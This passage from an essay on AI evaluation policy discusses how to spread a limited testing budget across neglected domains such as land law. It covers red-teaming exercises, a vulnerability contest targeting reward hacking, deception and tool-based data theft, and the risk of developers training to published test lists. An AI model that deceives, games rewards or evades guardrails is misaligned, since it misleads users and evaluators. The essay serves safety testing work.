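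The students also left much of the judgement to the AI. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. The flagging program reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges. The students kept its label for the type of failure in 96% of those, but recorded only 51 successful attacks. Since the students decided what counted as a success, some of the apparent improvement may come from the program's influence on their verdicts.

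This matters for recruiting specialists because a land lawyer is useful for knowing things the AI does not. Seeing the AI's verdict first could discourage the lawyer from using that knowledge, so organisers could ask for the lawyer's judgement before showing the AI's. The suggestions pose a similar but milder risk. Many students said the suggestions gave them ideas, but six said these also shaped or limited the attacks they wrote.

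Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI in online commerce. The interviewees wanted records detailed enough to repeat an attack after a fix, and they wanted to know what testers had covered as well as what they had found. One said the job was now to manage red-teaming agents. The sample was small and came from one industry, but the first two requests would be just as useful in a legal test.

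### Incident databases and press attention

An *incident database* is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. It could connect people who encounter the same fault separately, such as three lawyers who each have one misinformed client. But Gaikwad points out that these databases draw mostly on English-language news, which suggests that a fault usually has to interest a journalist before it appears in one.

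If so, the number of entries is a poor measure of harm. Suppose newspapers report one in ten failures of a dramatic kind and one in 1,000 of a dull kind. A database with 100 dramatic entries and ten dull ones would represent 1,000 dramatic failures and 10,000 dull ones. A failure that leads a farmer to file an appeal a week late belongs in the dull group. Even if a local newspaper covered the case, an editor who searched only English-language news would miss it.

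Court records could be an alternative, because courts record late appeals whether or not anyone is interested in them. But the records may not include the reason an appeal was late, so someone would have to ask the farmers.

### The costs of relying on users

Users who report faults do skilled work that companies seldom pay for, since most bounties don't cover reports of wrong answers. Some of the work is also unpleasant. Park and colleagues note that testers may have to read harmful material, or invent it to provoke a failure.

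Participation is also uneven. Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian speakers make up about 41% of internet users, but those languages accounted for fewer than 5% of the 600 public chatbot conversations that *Whose Facts Count?* sampled. A company that relied on volunteers with a similar mix of languages would hear mostly about faults in English. The people most at risk from a bad legal answer may also be the least able to take the time to document it.

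Finally, reporting is worthwhile only if someone responds. The Twitter users could see each other's tests and knew that employees were reading them, but Booking.com users who suspected that the site's hotel ratings were inflated had few ways to compare what they found. A lawyer who sends a correction through a feedback button also works alone. If no one answers, the lawyer has little reason to check a second deadline, and the developer may lose one of the few people who could check it.

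## How should a limited evaluation budget be divided?

Volunteers and unpaid specialists will examine some neglected domains, but evaluation teams can't rely on them. A team with a fixed budget still has to choose between testing a familiar danger again and testing a subject that nobody has examined.

### A rule for choosing the next test

Suppose the team scores each possible test by multiplying three numbers: the chance that the test reveals an unknown fault, the harm that finding the fault would prevent, and the chance that nobody else would have found it first. Harm can be in any unit, as long as the team uses the same one throughout. The figures are invented.

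| Area | Chance of revealing a fault | Harm averted | Chance nobody else finds it first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 0.001 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Neglected | 0.05 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Well tested, with far greater harm | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 2 |

In the first comparison, the team should test the neglected area, even though a fault there does only a fiftieth as much harm as one in the well-tested area. If a fault in the well-tested area would do 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, another test there is worth about 22 times as much as one in the neglected area. The two tests are worth the same when that harm is 450 units. Two people who accept the same rule can therefore disagree about where to test if they disagree about how bad the worst case would be.

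The rule leaves out cost. If a test in the neglected area needs a local lawyer and costs five times as much, its score per unit of money is 0.018, slightly below the 0.02 for the well-tested area. An automated auditor that can check answers against a statute would make the test cheaper and could reverse the ranking, even if the severity estimates stayed the same.

A test's value also depends on who else might find the fault. The 0.2 in the table is right only if the other finders would report it, but in a weapons test some of them may be attackers. If a quarter of them would exploit the fault, the third number rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the test is worth twice as much. The test for wrong appeal deadlines gets no such increase, because nobody is trying to exploit that fault.

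Scores also fall as tests accumulate. Suppose the chance of finding a new fault in the most dangerous area halves with every 1,000 tests. Its score would drop from 2 to 0.09 after about 4,500 tests, and the team should then start on the neglected area. A new model or method of attack would raise the score again. So even someone who cares mostly about severity has a reason to divide the budget, unless the money runs out before that score falls to 0.09.

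The least certain number is the chance of finding a fault where nobody has looked. The 0.05 is a guess, and the true value could be 0.3 or 0.0001. The first few tests in a neglected area are worth more than their score because they replace the guess with evidence.

### Letting results guide the next test

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested a way to learn these chances during an evaluation. It used 824 recorded trials in which an AI agent handled 70 airline tasks, such as cancelling a booking. Each task had an impact score from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an action that nobody can undo).

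Their method, called *Thompson sampling*, keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each task. At every step the program draws one rate at random from each range, multiplies it by the task's impact score, and runs the task with the highest result. A task with few trials has a wide range, so the program sometimes draws a high rate for it and runs it. If the AI keeps passing the task, the range narrows towards zero and the program turns to other tasks. The best version also estimated failure rates for untried tasks from their features, such as whether they involved a payment.

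The table compares this method with two simpler ones. One tested every task equally often. The other picked a task at random 10% of the time and otherwise chose the task with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate. Each percentage is the impact-weighted total of failures a method found, as a share of what a tester who knew every result in advance would have found.

| Trials allowed | Equal turns | Highest known risk, 10% random | Thompson sampling with task features |
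|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 82% | 86% |
| 300 | 37% | 83% | 90% |
| 700 | 81% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Equal turns did badly because 24 of the 70 tasks never failed, and the method kept returning to them. With 50 trials, it spent 34% of its budget on those tasks, while Thompson sampling spent 2.8%.

This is good evidence against spreading tests evenly when the aim is to find serious failures. It also suggests that choosing some tests at random need not ruin the results, since a method that did so for 10% of its tests still found most of the important failures. But Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did not run the same method without its random share, so we don't know exactly how much that share hurt its results. At 300 trials, the method with the fixed share fell behind Thompson sampling, which explores less as it learns.

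The results come from one airline environment, and all 70 tasks were already on a list, so even a random pick among them couldn't lead to a subject like land law. The impact scale would also give the farmer's question about the deadline the lowest score, because it is a request for information, even though a wrong answer would lose the appeal. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a faulty impact score could leave important tasks with too few tests, and that a task with few trials should count as "unexamined", not as safe.

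A team that instead wants to know an assistant's average error rate may do better to spread its budget over many questions, with few repeats of each.

### Weighting failures by exposure

A team could also rank problems by how often users meet them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying a model's failure rate by the *prevalence* of the subject, meaning its share of real queries. For harmful requests, the failure rate is one minus the refusal rate:

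exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

If requests of a certain kind make up 1% of all queries and a model refuses 95% of them, about one query in 2,000 gets a harmful answer.

The review applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. It took refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. Two of the four results printed in the main text do not follow from the formula. The printed inputs give about 0.0015 for violence and extremism, not 0.0115, and about 0.009 for sexual content, not 0.0012.

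The appendix lists the refusal rates for these two categories the other way round, and the formula works with those rates. The main text seems to have swapped both the refusal rates and the results between the categories.

| Category | Prevalence | Printed exposure | Recalculated from the main text | Recalculated from the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
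| Hate and toxicity | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |

After the correction, sexual content ranks first instead of violence, but the broader argument still holds. The model refused between 81% and 98% of requests in each of the four categories, yet estimated exposure differs across the categories by a factor of about 1,000.

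#### What exposure weighting does to small domains

A domain's exposure cannot be higher than its prevalence. If one query in 100,000 concerns the farmer's land law, exposure to errors there is at most 0.00001, even if the assistant gets every answer wrong. That is about the same as for self-harm, the lowest category in the table. If half the answers are wrong, exposure is 0.000005, about 2,300 times lower than for sexual content. A team that tested domains in order of exposure, highest first, would run out of money long before it reached land law.

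Ranking within each language would help. If one query in 5,000 is in the farmer's language, land law makes up 5% of the queries in that language and could rank near the top of its list. Someone would still have to decide how to divide the budget among languages.

Yearly averages can also hide short periods of heavy use. The University of Amsterdam (2025) points out that many Dutch voters use online voting tools only days before an election, and expects them to use chatbots in the same way. Dutch voting advice may be a negligible share of a chatbot's yearly traffic but still matter a great deal in the week before an election.

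#### Adding severity

Exposure doesn't measure whether a failure is a rude joke or a fatal instruction, so the review adds severity as a third factor. In its worked example, a platform with 1,000 daily users faces expected copyright liability of about $10,000 a year, given a failure rate of only 0.6% and about a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit. This is a sensible way to estimate a company's potential liability, but it includes almost none of the harm to people who are unlikely to sue, such as a farmer who loses a strip of land because of a foreign company's chatbot.

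Another example in the review is about mental-health advice for American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave inadequate replies at the same rate, 12.5%. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate depends on American survey data about how common each problem is and how many teenagers ask AI for help. A small country may have no such surveys, in which case its problems can't be included in the calculation.

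### Five ways to reach neglected areas

Since both severity and exposure tend to push small domains down the list, a team that wants to reach them needs a separate arrangement.

| Design | What it could reach | Main cost | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved share for random domains | Any domain on the lists used for the draw | Experts to check the answers | Developers or outside evaluators |
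| Bounties for new kinds of failure | Whatever outsiders think of trying | Prizes, and staff to judge entries | Developers |
| Rotating panels of specialists | Errors that only a professional or local would notice | Specialists' time | Professional bodies, charities or universities |
| Published lists of what was not tested | Nothing directly, but others can see where to look | Record-keeping | Developers and benchmark designers |
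| Unannounced sampling by a public body | Ordinary answers that a company had no chance to prepare | Inspectors and experts | Governments |

#### A reserved share

A team could set aside part of its budget to test domains chosen at random from lists of languages, occupations and statutes. This part can be small, as the IRS's random audits show.

Suppose a team has 10,000 hours of expert time a year and reserves a tenth of it for domains where it has no reason to expect failures. Checking 29 replies in a domain, at half an hour each, takes 14.5 hours and will usually turn up at least one error if one reply in ten is wrong. The reserved 1,000 hours would cover 68 domains. If one domain in 20 had errors at that rate, the team would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one such domain, and would find three on average.

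No AI developer is known to run such a lottery. The nearest practice is open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, in which testers still choose where to look. The EU's code of practice requires such testing, and METR (2025) includes it in a template for companies' safety frameworks that draws on the code.

#### Bounties for new kinds of failure

OpenAI tried something close to this in August 2025, with a $500,000 contest for finding previously unreported vulnerabilities in gpt-oss-20b. The model was free to download and could run on most laptops with 16 GB of memory, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so people could take part without special access. According to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 5,900 people took part, and the final ranking had more than 600 places. The prize money came to less than $840 per ranked place, which is cheap, though that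 figure leaves out the judges' time.

The contest was less open than its emphasis on novelty implied. OpenAI listed the vulnerabilities that interested it, including reward hacking, deception and theft of data through software tools. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, welcomed the contest but argued that a search for new attacks should not displace work on known weaknesses, such as poorer performance in some languages. A team from MCML, a research centre in Munich, reached the top 20 with an entry about getting round a model's safety guardrails. Evaluators already watch that subject closely, though this is only one entry.

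A contest could instead reward the first careful measurement of errors in a domain that nobody has reported on. Paying once per domain would stop an entrant from claiming 50 prizes for finding 50 deadlines that an AI got wrong in the same land code.

#### Rotating panels

The best example of a specialist panel comes from journalism, in a BBC-led study by the EBU, an association of broadcasters. According to *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from four assistants, in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20%.

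The panel included broadcasters from small countries such as Georgia and Lithuania, whose news few AI evaluators could check. Its members have an interest in the result because assistants compete with them for audiences. The assistants have also changed since 2025. The EBU concluded that the problems did not depend on language, so assistants do not always do worst in languages with few speakers.

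The work was manageable because so many organisations shared it. Each broadcaster judged about 140 answers on average, which would take 70 hours at half an hour per answer. Lawyers, vets or pharmacists could organise something similar through their own associations.

A panel that rotated through the 436 groups in the international list of occupations, covering 20 each year, would need almost 22 years to finish, and by then the assistants it tested first would be long out of use. Choosing the order by lottery would at least stop the best-known professions from always going first.

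So far such panels have mostly returned to one subject. The EBU wants to continue its research on a rolling basis, and Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity that published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, has begun a series of reports on chatbots.

#### Published lists of gaps

Nobody can list everything that a test left out, but a developer could publish a grid of occupations and languages, showing how many replies a qualified person had checked for each combination. With 436 occupations and 50 languages, the grid would have 21,800 cells, and most would contain a zero. An outside group with a small grant could then see, for example, that nobody had checked legal answers in a particular language.

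*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends that benchmark designers document their benchmarks' blind spots, which only about a third clearly do. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) offers a way to reward those who do. It initially assumes that users will misread a benchmark's results in every way on its list, then raises the benchmark's score for each specific step its designers take to prevent this.

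Outsiders have also publicly identified gaps in a developer's testing. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of how dangerous its gpt-oss models could become after hostile retraining, and noted what OpenAI had done about each of METR's recommendations. For example, OpenAI had published data on refusals but no clear criteria for classing a model as highly capable. The review listed gaps in the method for testing one severe risk. A list of untested subjects would be simpler to write, provided the developer kept records of what it had tested.

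#### Unannounced public sampling

European authorities already have much of the power they would need to test AI systems covertly. The EU's rules for checking products on the market (EUR-Lex, 2024) let them make unannounced inspections and obtain samples "under a cover identity". According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, these rules apply to AI systems, and authorities can use both powers remotely. An inspector could presumably open an ordinary account and question an assistant without the company knowing.

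But the authorities have to choose targets by risk, using factors such as known hazards, a company's past record, complaints and media reports. An error nobody has noticed won't appear in any of these. Germany's regulator also uses complaints to plan its checks and covers only high-risk systems, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Market surveillance*. A general assistant that answers a farmer's question probably falls outside that category.

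The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, faces a similar limit. It may evaluate a model when a company's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, according to RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. The detailed procedure took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

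Funding also favours testing suspected systems over randomly chosen ones. EU countries may let authorities reclaim their costs from companies that break the rules, and the AI Office can do the same, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. Taxpayers pay for tests that find nothing wrong, as most tests of randomly chosen systems would.

A public body has tested chatbots on a national subject, though it did not choose the subject by lottery. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established voting tools. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. The authority needed no new method to find this, but it had an obvious reason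 to look because the election was a week away.

### Objections to spreading the effort

#### Missing a catastrophe

In the illustration, moving one test from the most dangerous area to the neglected one loses a score of 2 and gains 0.09. If a team's figures are similar and it is short of money to test its most severe risks, it should not use that money to fund a lottery.

But the money can come from tests in the ordinary well-tested area. Moving a test out of that area, which scores 0.02, is a gain, and many published benchmarks cover familiar harms that are far from catastrophic. A developer could therefore fund its tests for severe risks first and take the reserved share from what remains. It could also suspend the lottery when a new model shows an unexpected and dangerous ability. It should announce the suspension and set an end date, because there will always be something more urgent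 to test than land law, and the suspension could otherwise last indefinitely.

#### More reports than anyone can fix

Finding a fault prevents harm only if someone acts on it. If developers fixed one in ten of the faults found in neglected areas, the score there would fall from 0.09 to 0.009, below that of the ordinary well-tested area. Maintainers of open-source software have already received more reports than they could handle.

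A team can limit the problem by keeping its sample small enough for the developer to follow up on the failures it finds. If the developer can deal with 20 bad domains a year, and one domain in 20 is bad, the team can sample about 400 a year. It should also report an error rate for each domain instead of reporting every error separately. A finding that an assistant gets 30% of legal deadlines wrong calls for a general remedy, such as making the assistant look up the statute before it answers.

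Some remedies don't require changing the model. The corrective measures in the EU's product rules include clear warnings and direct alerts to users at risk. A notice telling users to confirm appeal deadlines with the court would have saved the farmer's case if the farmer had read it. People tend to ignore warnings that appear everywhere, so developers would do better to show this one only where tests had found a problem.

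#### Helping abusers, or developers who train to the test

A list of gaps could help an attacker if it revealed, for example, that nobody had tested whether a model refuses weapons requests in Yoruba. Developers should share such gaps only with evaluators, in private, until they have closed them. Secrecy has limited benefit, because an attacker with a translation program can try Yoruba anyway. Most gaps in the grid pose no such danger, since a criminal could do little with the knowledge that nobody has checked an assistant's advice on sheep diseases.

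Developers might also train their models on the listed subjects. This is useful if it teaches an assistant the land code, but the results will mislead evaluators who treat the improved subjects as typical of the rest. Suppose an assistant gets 30% of answers wrong in each of 1,000 neglected domains, and its developer publishes a list of 100 of them and cuts the error rate there to 5%. An evaluator who tests only the listed domains will see 5%, while the average across all 1,000 is still 27.5%. To measure the rest, evaluators would have to keep drawing from the other 900 domains and keep their questions private.
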